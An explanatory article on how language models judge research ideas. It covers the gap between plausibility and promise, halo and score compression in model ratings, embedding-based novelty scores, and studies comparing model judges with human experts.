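# Whether language models judging research ideas confuse plausibility with promise

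## What a rating of a research idea asks, and how a model gives one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then write new text. Since about 2024, researchers have used them to propose ideas for new studies and to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, jobs that only scientists used to do. A model used for judging is called a *model judge*. It reads a research idea, a proposal or a paper and returns a score, a ranking or a written review, often with separate marks for qualities such as novelty, feasibility, soundness and expected impact.

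A research idea that will probably fail can still be a better use of a month than one that looks very likely to work but has almost no value. A judge that gives high marks to whatever looks likely to work, or merely reads well, will steer laboratories toward safe projects of little value. Its separate scores will also make its judgment look more detailed than it was.

### Scores, pairs, tournaments and reviews

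The simplest method is to show the model one idea and a written scale and ask for a number. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, call this standalone scoring. Their judges give each research question 0 to 3 points each for originality, addressing a gap in the literature, and non-obviousness. The method takes little compute because the model reads each idea only once. But the judge has to apply the same standard to every idea, and models are not good at this. They tend to crowd their ratings into a narrow band, a problem called score compression. In *Before the Action* (2026), rubric scores for fifteen models' hypotheses spanned less than one point on a five-point scale.

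In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two ideas instead of rating each on a scale. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tried both methods on 1,200 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Models predicted review scores and decisions poorly when asked for them directly. The researchers also rewrote the papers as project proposals and showed them to the models in pairs, one accepted and one rejected. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the accepted one in 71.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

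The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of ideas (200 ideas make 19,900 pairs), so most systems run a tournament instead of comparing every pair. Si and colleagues used the Swiss system from chess. In each round, an idea is compared with another that has a similar number of points, and the winner gains a point. Five rounds for 200 ideas take 500 comparisons. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating model agents that uses Elo ratings, also from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200, and a win raises its rating by more when the opponent had a higher rating. For the top-ranked hypotheses, the model writes out a debate of several turns before it decides. The rest get a single quick comparison.

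Co-Scientist also produces written reviews. A first pass discards obviously flawed hypotheses without searching the literature. A second pass searches for related papers, and a third breaks the hypothesis into assumptions and checks each separately. The reviews guide later rounds of writing and ranking.

A tournament ranks ideas finely, but the ranking is based only on the judge's assessments. Gottweis and colleagues report that Elo ratings kept rising as Co-Scientist worked on 203 research goals. Taken alone, this shows only that the judge rated the later hypotheses higher. To assess whether they were better science, the team used expert ratings and laboratory experiments.

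### Where the ranking decides what gets tested

This matters because not every idea gets tested. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind's essay on AI agents in science, argues that agents have made ideas abundant and easy to produce, while testing remains slow and expensive. In the study by Si and colleagues, the system wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and the tournament chose the few that human experts would read. When the first author picked the best 49 ideas by hand from the same output, only 17 matched the tournament's choice.

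In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system of that name, from the research organisation FutureHouse, to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. A model judge compared ten possible laboratory tests in pairs, and its top choice, a measure of how well retinal cells clear away debris, determined the experiment. Robin then proposed thirty existing drugs, the judge ranked those too, and the researchers tested the top five. Wrong rejections are much harder to count than wrong approvals in such a ranking, because a poor drug near the top fails in the laboratory, while a good drug in twentieth place is never tested.

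In some fields, many ideas can be tested automatically. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) presents a system that turns hundreds of ideas about training language models into code and runs them in parallel, so the results help sort the ideas. The number of experiments is still limited, so *AIM* (2026) treats automated research as a search over ideas within that limit. For open-ended ideas, no program can compute a score in advance. Developers therefore rely on a model judge's ratings of novelty and quality, or on similarity to later papers, as *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) points out.

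### What the judge has in front of it

"Research idea" can refer to several things, which give a judge very different amounts of information. Sinhahajari and colleagues distinguish a gap, something missing from the literature, from a *research question*, which opens that gap to study without committing to a method. An *idea* in their sense adds the method. A judge can compare a question with earlier work and ask whether it is new or too narrow, but feasibility is barely an issue because there is nothing yet to build.

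A *proposal* adds the plan. The template of Si and colleagues has fields for the problem, the motivation, the method, step-by-step experiments, worked test cases and a fallback if the method fails. With a plan, a judge can look for faults in the design, such as an unfair comparison or test data that leak into training, but there are still no results. A *finished paper* adds the results, months of rewriting and an argument that the authors shaped after they knew those results.

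A good record of judging papers therefore does not carry over to proposals, which people also seem to find harder to judge. Si and colleagues split each item's human reviewers into two halves and measured how often the halves agreed on which items belonged in the top and bottom quarters. Agreement was 71.9% for ICLR papers but only 56.1% for ideas without results, not far above chance. They attribute the gap mostly to the missing experiments, which seems right, though the two groups of reviewers also used different review forms.

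### Five qualities that can come apart

| Quality | What a rating should measure | An idea high on it and low on another |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | How far the idea goes beyond existing work in a way that matters to experts | Training a thousand of the largest models with only their random starting values changed: perhaps new, but not feasible for a university |
| Feasibility | Whether a team can carry out the work with the means it has | Running a well-known method on one more public dataset: a week's work, with almost no novelty |
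| Soundness | Whether the proposed study could support the conclusion it aims at | A careful trial of reading speed in two nearly identical fonts: sound, with little expected impact |
| Probability of being true | How likely the central claim is to hold | The claim that an effective painkiller relieves pain, in a study with no comparison group: true, but the study is unsound |
| Expected impact | How much the idea would change later work if someone pursued it | A search for a cheap room-temperature superconductor: great impact, but any one candidate material will probably fail |

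The painkiller example shows the distinction that is easiest to miss. Whether a study is sound does not depend on whether the claim it tests is true. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction when it tests whether models can reject a flawed research plan before anyone runs it. On average, the twelve models it tested approved 74.0% of the unsound plans.

Real rating forms mix qualities that the table separates. Si and colleagues gave their human reviewers unusually careful definitions, with a description for most points on each ten-point scale. Feasibility meant that a typical doctoral student could do the work in one to two months with limited computing power. But the lowest feasibility score also covers ideas that make no sense and flawed experiments, so the scale partly measures soundness. Their scale for expected effectiveness combines the reviewer's confidence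 with the size of the expected improvement. A 6 means a decent chance of a moderate gain, and a 10 means great confidence in a large one. An idea with a small chance of an enormous gain doesn't fit naturally anywhere on this scale.

### Plausibility, promise and polish

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) says the hard part of automated discovery is deciding which candidates are "actually correct or promising". These are two different judgments. *Plausibility* is how likely an idea seems to be true or to work, given what the judge knows. *Promise* is how worthwhile the idea is to pursue, given its chance of success, its value if it succeeds and the resources needed to test it.

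Philosophers of science have argued over this distinction for decades. In 1977 Larry Laudan separated the context of acceptance from the context of pursuit. Fischer explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that scientists in the context of acceptance choose which theory to treat as if it were true. In the context of pursuit they choose what to work on next, and they can sensibly work on something they do not believe. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, treat that choice as an investment under uncertainty, in which the expected gain in knowledge has to justify the resources spent. They draw on Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood" while each one takes time, energy and money to verify. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) Peirce imagines a man who claims to turn lead into gold, and answers him,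 "I haven't time to make gold." In this example, the claim's improbability counts against it only because it makes the test a poor use of time.

*Polish* refers to features of the writing, such as fluency, confidence and claims of importance, that can change while the idea stays the same. To limit its effect, Si and colleagues had a model rewrite every idea in one common style before the human reviewers saw it.

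Three invented ideas show how much the judgments can differ. Idea A is a small adjustment to a method that already works, with a 0.8 chance of success and a value of 1, in whatever unit the laboratory chooses. Idea B is a strange new mechanism with a 0.05 chance of success and a value of 40. Idea C is a fluent theory that fits every possible result, so it can't be tested.

Multiplying an idea's chance of success by the value of that success gives its expected value, the average gain per idea over many similar ideas. For A it is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and for B it is 0.05 × 40 = 2.0. A hundred ideas like A would yield about 80 units and a hundred like B about 200, although about 95 of the B ideas would fail. No result would count as success for C, so its expected value is zero.

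Suppose a full project costs 0.5, and a first test that reliably shows whether the idea will fail costs 0.1. The laboratory always pays for the test, but pays for the project only if the idea passes. The expected value after costs is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.3 for A and 0.05 × (40 − 0.5) − 0.1 = 1.875 for B.

| Idea | Expected value | Net gain, full project at once | Net gain, cheap test first |
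|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | no test exists |

The test adds nothing to A, which would usually work anyway. It helps B because it stops most of the failures early. If the full project cost 2.5 instead, B would lose 0.5 on average without the test and gain 1.775 with it. So a judge of promise, unlike a judge of plausibility, has to consider how cheaply someone could find out that an idea is wrong.

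A judge of promise ranks the three ideas B, A, C. A judge of plausibility ranks them A, C, B, placing C above B because C sounds reasonable and no known fact contradicts it. A judge influenced by polish may well rank C first. Peirce would not have accepted C, except as a convenient way of talking, because it makes no verifiable prediction.

In real research, nobody knows that B's chance is 0.05 and not 0.01, and at 0.01 its expected value falls to 0.4, below A's. Duerr and Fischer themselves doubt that such weighing is usually numerical. A failure can also be worth something. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. A laboratory that can fund only one project may reasonably prefer A.

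Ranking by plausibility works when every candidate would bring a similar benefit at a similar cost, because the likeliest one is then also the most promising. Robin's thirty drugs came fairly close to this, since all of them were aimed at one disease and went through the same laboratory test. Its judge ranked them by scientific rationale, pharmacological profile and the quality of the supporting literature. Co-Scientist takes on much wider questions. Its default criteria are fit with the research goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. They don't include the size of the benefit, though scientists can add their own criteria.

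### Measuring agreement

A *correlation coefficient*, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Among the human reviewers of Si and colleagues, the overall score had a correlation of 0.854 with excitement and 0.097 with feasibility, so it was almost unrelated to whether a student could do the work. A *rank correlation* compares positions in two rankings instead of scores. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that a judge puts in the right order, and guessing gets half of them right on average. The plausibility order A, C, B and the promise order B, A, C have a usual rank correlation of −0.5 and agree on only one of three pairs, with both placing A above C.

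A judge that scores every idea two points higher than human reviewers do still correlates perfectly with them, because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. Accuracy depends on the material being judged. The Claude 3.5 ranker that picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs did much worse on the ideas in the same study. Si and colleagues took the ideas that human reviewers had scored in the top and bottom quarters, and the ranker put 53.3% of them on the correct side of its own median.

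Correlations between scores from a single judge are even harder to interpret. Novelty and excitement scores had a correlation of 0.719 in the same human reviews. New ideas may be more exciting, or the correlation may partly reflect the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression makes their separate ratings more similar.

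## How to tell separate ratings from one rating repeated

The halo effect matters more in a model judge than in a human reviewer, because developers often ask a model for five scores in a single reply and use each as a separate filter. If all five scores come from one overall impression, a laboratory that screens ideas for novelty and then for feasibility is applying the same filter twice.

### Four faults that look alike

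A judge might give an idea 7 for novelty, 7 for feasibility, 8 for soundness and 7 overall, then give the next ten ideas almost the same marks. Any of four faults could cause this pattern, so it isn't necessarily a halo effect.

| Fault | What happens | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Halo | An overall impression pulls the separate scores together | Correlations that remain after subtracting real differences in quality, or an edit to one quality that moves the scores for others |
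| Compression | The scores sit in a narrow band | The spread of scores for ideas that independent raters place far apart |
| Wrong cue | The scores differ from one another, but at least one follows something other than the quality it names | Pairs of texts that differ in one known respect, or later outcomes that depend on the quality |
| Bad weighting | The overall score leans on the wrong parts | Separate scores, overall scores and an outcome for the same ideas |

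Each fault can occur without the others. A judge that scores every idea between 7.0 and 7.4 may still fully distinguish novelty from feasibility within that range. A judge whose novelty score rises with rare words and whose feasibility score rises with familiar ones gives two distinct scores without measuring either quality. Spreading scores over a wider range therefore won't remove a halo effect. If the judge lacks the knowledge to rate a criterion, asking about each criterion separately won't provide it.

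Reliance on a wrong cue is the easiest fault to miss, because the scores look normal. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) says a valid judge's score should hold steady when the quality in question stays the same and move when that quality changes. The paper proves that a judge can meet either requirement and still fail the other by any amount. Agreement with existing labels doesn't establish validity either, since scorers blind to the quality in question reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

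### One impression behind several scores

A small model makes the problem of halo exact. Put every rating on a scale where its variance, the usual measure of spread, is 1. Then treat each rating as a shared impression of the idea plus a part of its own:

rating = √s × (shared impression) + √(1 − s) × (own part)

The shared impression and the ratings' own parts each have variance 1 and are unrelated to one another, so *s* is the share of each rating's variance that comes from the shared impression. A novelty rating and a feasibility rating of the same idea have only that impression in common, so their correlation is √s × √s = s. If 80% of each rating's variance is shared, the two ratings correlate at 0.8.

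Two ratings with a correlation of 0.8 still differ. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, or a standard deviation of about 0.63. But the best single summary of five such ratings captures (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 84% of their total variance, so the other four dimensions add little. The shared impression can also affect some ratings more than others. If it supplies 90% of the variance in the novelty rating and 40% in the feasibility rating, their correlation is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

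This arithmetic doesn't show where the shared impression comes from. Good ideas may be good in several ways at once, because a careful researcher who knows the field tends to propose work that is new, sound and feasible. Real merit might account for 70% of the variance in each rating and halo for 10%, or the reverse. If merit and halo are unrelated, the raw correlation is 0.8 either way, so a high raw correlation can't show which of them produced it.

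A low correlation between novelty and feasibility ratings does not rule out a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of an idea influences both. Suppose the halo accounts for 20% of the variance in each rating, and the rest of the novelty rating correlates at −0.25 with the rest of the feasibility rating because untried methods are harder to carry out. The raw correlation is then 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 0, even though the halo affects both ratings.

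### Subtracting the real differences

Measuring residual halo requires several raters who score the same items. The analyst estimates each item's real quality from all the scores, uses that estimate to predict each rater's scores, and subtracts the predictions from the actual scores to get residuals. If a rater's residuals are correlated across criteria, that rater has an overall impression of the item that the quality estimate doesn't explain.

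Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied this method to 12 model judges, after fixing the hypotheses and the rules of analysis in advance. The judges scored student essays, not research ideas. The main set was 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and each judge scored every essay three times on five competencies, from 0 to 200 each. The prediction comes from a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

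log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

The left side compares the chance of a score in category *k* with the chance of a score one category lower. On the right, θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ the effect of the particular repetition and τ_k the height of the step between the two categories. If the model predicts 120 on every competency and the judge gives 160 on all five, all five residuals are positive. Sunkavalli put the residuals on a common scale, correlated them for each of the ten pairs of competencies, and averaged the correlations to get the judge's residual halo.

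Raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges, compared with 0.64 for the pooled human scores on the same essays. After the subtraction, the judges' residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. So the judges carried overall impressions from one competency to another, but much less than the raw correlations suggest.

Whether people do the same to a greater or lesser degree turned out to depend on the comparison. In the planned test, Sunkavalli set the judges against trained raters of American school essays, whose pooled residual halo was 0.148. The judges exceeded this by more than the required margin of 0.10, but only by a further 0.016, and the two groups had scored different essays in different languages on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the American essays on the human raters' own criteria:

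| Essay set | Residual halo of the judges | Median judge | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli still calls the question unresolved, partly because this check came after the first result was known. The human figures may also be too high, since the same raters showed residual halo of only 0.00 to 0.26 when the calculation left out the model judges. With 11 model judges and two people in the pool, the estimate of an essay's real quality probably leans towards the judges. Any disagreement the people had with the judges would then count as human halo, which would make the models look better by comparison.

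The audit weakens the idea that halo is peculiar to language models. Its method would be hard to apply to research ideas, though, because it needs a decent estimate of real quality to subtract, and Si and colleagues found that two halves of a reviewer panel barely agreed on which ideas were good.

### Damaging one quality at a time

Experiments avoid this difficulty by changing one quality of a text and checking how all the scores change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the usual judges. They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for the fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency of summaries correlated with each other more than human scores did. Sometimes GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion matched human scores for a different criterion better than human scores for the same one.

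They then wrote 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones alone, and applied them to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. Forty annotators judged a sample to check which criteria each edit ought to affect. In an example of one kind, the edited summary of a conversation says a man recommended Apple tablets when he had advised against them, but the sentences are still grammatical. For this kind of edit, GPT-3.5 lowered its score for contradiction by 3.68 points on average, as it should, but it also lowered its scores for fluency by 2.80 and grammar by 2.78.

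The criteria were not completely confused, since spelling mistakes lowered a text's grammar score by 3.65 points but its informativeness score by only 0.61. Some scores were also too insensitive to relevant damage, as putting the sentences in the wrong order lowered the coherence score by only 0.15. GPT-4 was better at detecting damage relevant to a criterion but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Longer definitions of the criteria hardly changed the pattern, and an explicit instruction to consider only the given criterion brought small, unstable gains.

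A year later, in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) reported even greater overlap between criteria. Four judges, all now several generations old, compared chatbot answers to 500 hard questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. By the arithmetic above, if all five criteria correlated at 0.93, a single number would capture about 94% of their variance. Feuer and colleagues also used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors that could produce many observed scores, and found that the supposedly separate criteria loaded on the same factors.

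One of their diagnostics would also suit research ideas. It divides the average correlation between two criteria by the typical correlation within each criterion, across questions. If correctness scores on different questions correlate with one another at 0.6, completeness scores at 0.5, and the two criteria with each other at 0.5, the ratio is 0.5 / √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.91. By the usual rule, criteria with a ratio above 0.85 are too close to count as distinct. Like a raw correlation, though, the ratio can't separate halo from real merit, because the chatbots in the comparison differed in ability, and a better chatbot will often write answers that are both more correct and more complete.

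One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this by default, citing work on halo in human ratings that goes back to Edward Thorndike in 1920. When Sunkavalli tried it on 125 of the Brazilian essays with six cheap judges, median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Part of that fall may come from random variation between requests, which affects each score separately and so lowers the correlations without making any score more accurate. Hu and colleagues asked for one criterion at a time and still found the confusion. In the chatbot study, separate requests changed the chatbots' scores a great deal but did not change their order.

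### Scores that separate and still miss

By contrast, a newer study of research texts found only weak correlations between ratings. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee 276 finance papers from 2024 conferences. It scored each paper four times for originality, significance, correctness and exposition, and they averaged the four results. Correctness had a correlation of 0.05 with originality and −0.08 with significance, and originality had a correlation of 0.29 with significance. The scores may have other problems, but correlations this low show that they are not one rating repeated.

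Some halo effect could still be present despite such low correlations. If a conference committee accepts papers for being either very careful or very important, few accepted papers will be weak on both. This selection lowers the correlation between the two qualities and could offset a halo effect that raises it. Even so, sorting the papers by correctness score gives a plainly different ranking from sorting them by significance score.

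Lu and colleagues then looked at which papers the three leading finance journals had published within two years. A correctness score one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly double the odds of publication, and the exposition score predicted publication nearly as well. The originality and significance scores did not predict it, although they were clearly distinct from the correctness score and editors say these qualities matter most in deciding what to publish. GPT-5's scores showed the same split between those that predicted publication and those that did not.

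That result is consistent with the scores following a wrong cue, but it doesn't show which one. They might follow claims of importance in the abstract, how fashionable the topic is, or nothing stable, and only experiments that rewrite the text can distinguish these possibilities. Also, just 18 of the 276 papers reached the three journals, so the plausible ranges for the effects of correctness and originality overlap, and the analysis could have missed a modest amount of information in the originality score.

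The evidence that ratings of research ideas are not one score repeated comes from *InnoEval* (2026), which presents a system for evaluating such ideas. The system's significance scores correlated strongly with novelty and validity, and its feasibility scores with validity, while novelty correlated slightly negatively with validity and feasibility. *InnoEval* treats this pattern as a sign that the system captures what makes an idea good, because scientists would expect it. But a judge that had only learned that novel ideas are supposed to be risky would produce the same pattern without assessing any particular idea. Clarity scores correlated positively with every other score. *InnoEval* explains this by saying that an idea has to be clear before anyone can judge the rest, but clear writing may equally have raised the other scores.

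### Narrow scores

The finance papers also show that scores can be compressed into a narrow range without a halo effect. GPT-4o's overall scores averaged 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. An editor who sent every paper above 75 to human referees would have excluded almost none. But ranking the papers by score was still informative, because a paper that scored 2.4 points higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of the three journals, a rise of 2.9 percentage points on a base of 6.5%.

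Noisy human marks can exaggerate compression. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them, out of 1,000. But some essays land in the top fifth because the human marker was generous, and any second rater will then seem too harsh on them, an effect called regression to the mean. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the American essays by one human rater's score and compared the judges with the other rater. Compression was clear on two of the four essay sets, absent on one and reversed on the last. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) likewise used a held-out human review to sort conference papers, and found that scores in fully model-written reviews barely rose with quality.

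### What goes into the overall score

A judge can score each criterion well and still reach a poor overall verdict. One check is to predict the overall score from the separate ones and see how much remains unexplained. When Feuer and colleagues did this for their chatbot judges, the five criteria left 26% of the overall verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning. The DeepSeek figure is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect correlations between criteria, because a single impression strong enough to determine all five scores should also affect the verdict. After conversion to Elo ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the result, so a tournament can hide a judge's incoherence.

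GPT-4o's verdicts on the finance papers were more coherent. A weighted sum of its four other scores, fitted to the correlations that Lu and colleagues published, explains 74% of the variation in the overall score. The weights are 0.47 for correctness, 0.37 for significance, 0.28 for originality and 0.27 for exposition. Significance and originality, which did not predict publication, make up nearly half of the total weight. As one would expect, the overall score predicted publication slightly worse than correctness or exposition did alone, though with 18 published papers the difference is uncertain. When Lu and colleagues also gave the model a well-known guide for human referees that stresses importance, the correctness score still predicted publication, but the overall score no longer did.

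People weigh the parts strangely too. Si and colleagues report these correlations among their expert reviewers' scores for research ideas:

| | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.725 | 0.854 | 0.097 | 0.642 |
| Novelty | | 0.719 | −0.073 | 0.357 |
| Excitement | | | −0.031 | 0.565 |
| Feasibility | | | | 0.251 |

The reviewers' novelty and feasibility scores had a correlation of −0.073, which is evidence against a strong halo effect across the whole form. The reviewers also gave feasibility almost no weight in their overall scores. A narrow range of feasibility scores doesn't explain this, because they varied as much as the novelty scores. Excitement is itself close to an overall judgment, so it is fairer to leave it out and fit a weighted sum of the other three ratings to the overall score. That gives novelty a weight of 0.57, effectiveness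 0.43 and feasibility 0.03, and explains 69% of the variance in the overall score.

An idea's promise depends partly on the time and money needed to test it, and these overall scores take very little account of either because they give feasibility almost no weight. A reviewer could reply that a good idea is worth some trouble, or that a student can trim an ambitious plan. But a model judge that learned to match the scores closely would also learn to give feasibility too little weight.

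The weights shifted when experts had results to look at. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), experts rated projects that other researchers had carried out, using a form with a soundness score but no feasibility score. The overall score correlated at 0.616 with novelty, 0.635 with soundness and 0.654 with effectiveness. The same kind of fit gives weights of 0.38 for novelty, 0.31 for soundness and 0.41 for effectiveness, so novelty no longer had the largest weight.

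## Novelty: new to the field or only new-sounding

Novelty had the largest weight when the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues rated untested ideas, and it is the hardest quality to judge from the text alone. Identical proposals written in 2015 and 2026 could differ completely in novelty. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, start from the premise that a paper is novel only relative to a body of earlier work. A model judge therefore has to compare the idea with papers it remembers from training or papers it is given, then decide whether the difference would matter to experts.

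### Distance from earlier papers

Many automatic systems replace both steps with a measure of distance. A program turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts on similar subjects, and compares the lists. *Navigating Ideation Space* tests one such score as a baseline: the 2026 paper finds the most similar earlier paper and sets novelty at 1 minus the similarity. The benchmark of Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, mixes distance with a model's opinion, both on a scale from 0 to 5:

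novelty = 0.7 × (score from dissimilarity) + 0.3 × (model's own estimate)

Suppose the model correctly gives an old idea a score of 1, but the idea's unusual wording gives it a dissimilarity score of 4.5. The final score is 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.45, well above the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues compared their system's other three scores with expert judgments, but not this one.

An idea's distance from published papers can be a misleading sign of its novelty. Nonsense is far from every published paper, and so is a known mechanism under a new name. *NoveltyScope* (2026), which presents an assistant for checking novelty, warns that papers with different terminology may describe a similar mechanism. An important new idea, on the other hand, may share almost all its vocabulary with a standard method but change one assumption that everyone had accepted.

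Liu and Zhai tested novelty scores by changing the pool of earlier papers and checking whether the scores changed in the right direction. A score based on the nearest paper in the pool fell almost every time they added a copy of the paper being scored, and 99% of the time when they added a paraphrase. It fell only 66% of the time when they reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and spread them across several papers in the pool.

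Such a score does even worse on real objections to novelty. The two researchers collected 197 cases from conference reviews in which a reviewer had disputed a submission's novelty by naming an earlier paper. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered the score in only 25% of them. The named paper was typically about the eighth nearest to the submission, so adding it could not change a score that depends only on the nearest one.

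### RQ-Bench: two experts against two model judges

Model judges can in principle assess novelty better than a distance measure can, because they can reason about what an idea adds. Sinhahajari and colleagues built RQ-Bench, released in June 2026, to test this on research questions, which have no method or results to complicate the judgment. They started with about 200,000 computer science papers from 2025 and early 2026 and kept only highly cited ones published in a journal or at a conference. Models identified the earlier work that had influenced each paper, the gaps its authors saw in that work, and the paper's own contributions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then used this material to write the research questions behind each paper. The final set has 1,434 questions from 746 papers. For a sample of 50, human checkers confirmed that the paper addressed the question.

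Six models then read the same influential earlier papers and proposed five questions each. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave every question the three scores for originality, addressing a gap and non-obviousness. A question gets 0 for non-obviousness if any reader would propose it as the next experiment, and 3 if it takes a striking angle that the earlier papers do not hint at. The judges scored each question alone, and then scored the authors' question side by side with a model's five. GPT-5.5 did best:

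| Score | Authors' question, mean | Best of GPT-5.5's five, mean | Both judges prefer GPT-5.5, scoring alone | Both judges prefer GPT-5.5, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 2.03 | 2.79 | 38.4% | 46.0% |
| Addressing a gap | 1.98 | 2.98 | 53.2% | 63.4% |
| Non-obviousness | 1.55 | 2.08 | 27.2% | 49.1% |

The means come from scoring alone. Side-by-side scoring produced fewer ties, and most of the broken ties went to GPT-5.5.

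These win rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because each contest compared the best of five GPT-5.5 questions with a single question from the authors. If a judge scored all six at random and never gave ties, the best of the five would still win 83% of the time. In Gemini's side-by-side verdicts on non-obviousness, GPT-5.5 won 79.3% of contests and tied 12.4%, about what random scoring would produce. A small Qwen model lost 39.6% of its contests, far more than the one in six expected from random scoring, so Gemini evidently rated that model's typical question below the authors'.

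The comparison with people is stronger evidence. For 50 cases from language processing and machine learning, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, without knowing which was which. They judged only non-obviousness, using the same written scale as the models.

| Rater | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
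| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

In one case, the earlier paper introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The authors' question was how to build tree search, which such programs use to look ahead, into the training of language models so that the models get feedback on each step of their reasoning. GPT-5.5's question was what AlphaZero would need in order to play shogi well under the entering-king rule, which covers kings that cross the board. Both experts chose the authors' question, and both models chose the one about shogi.

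The experts gave the same verdict as each other in 60% of cases and the two models in 52%, while agreement between an expert and a model ranged from 22% to 40%. But raters with different overall preferences will often disagree even if their judgments of particular cases are unrelated. Experts 1 and 2 would both choose the authors' question in 0.78 × 0.56 = 44% of cases by chance, and agreement on the other two verdicts brings the total to 49%. The same calculation for every pair gives:

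| Pair | Actual agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 60% | 49% |
| The two models | 52% | 47% |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |

So the experts and the models differed mainly in which kind of question they favoured overall. The 50 cases are too few to show whether they also disagreed about which of GPT-5.5's questions were stronger. Even the experts' agreement with each other was only modestly above chance.

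Expert 2's preference came down to 28 cases against 19, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Expert 1's split of 39 to 7 is too uneven to be chance, but it is one person's opinion. The best-of-five selection used model scores, so it favoured questions that the model judges like and probably raised the models' figures of 82% and 52%. It can't explain why the experts leaned the other way, and it should have helped GPT-5.5 with them too if the models' scores tracked what the experts value.

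The reference questions also had advantages. Gemini wrote them with access to the finished, highly cited papers they came from, so they point toward research that is known to have worked. An expert in the field may also have recognised some of them. Gemini judged the questions too, but this doesn't explain the result, since any preference for its own prose would have favoured the reference questions.

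### Questions that stay too close to one paper

The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow, small variations on the earlier paper instead of new directions. Yet Sinhahajari and colleagues found that the generated questions resembled the earlier papers less than the authors' questions did. When there was a single earlier paper, its average similarity to the authors' question was 0.612, compared with 0.590 for GPT-5.5's question. A second embedding model gave 0.538 and 0.458. A novelty score based on distance from the earlier paper would therefore have been higher for the generated questions. One likely reason is that a question about a small detail, such as the entering-king rule, uses words that are missing from a summary of the paper's main contributions.

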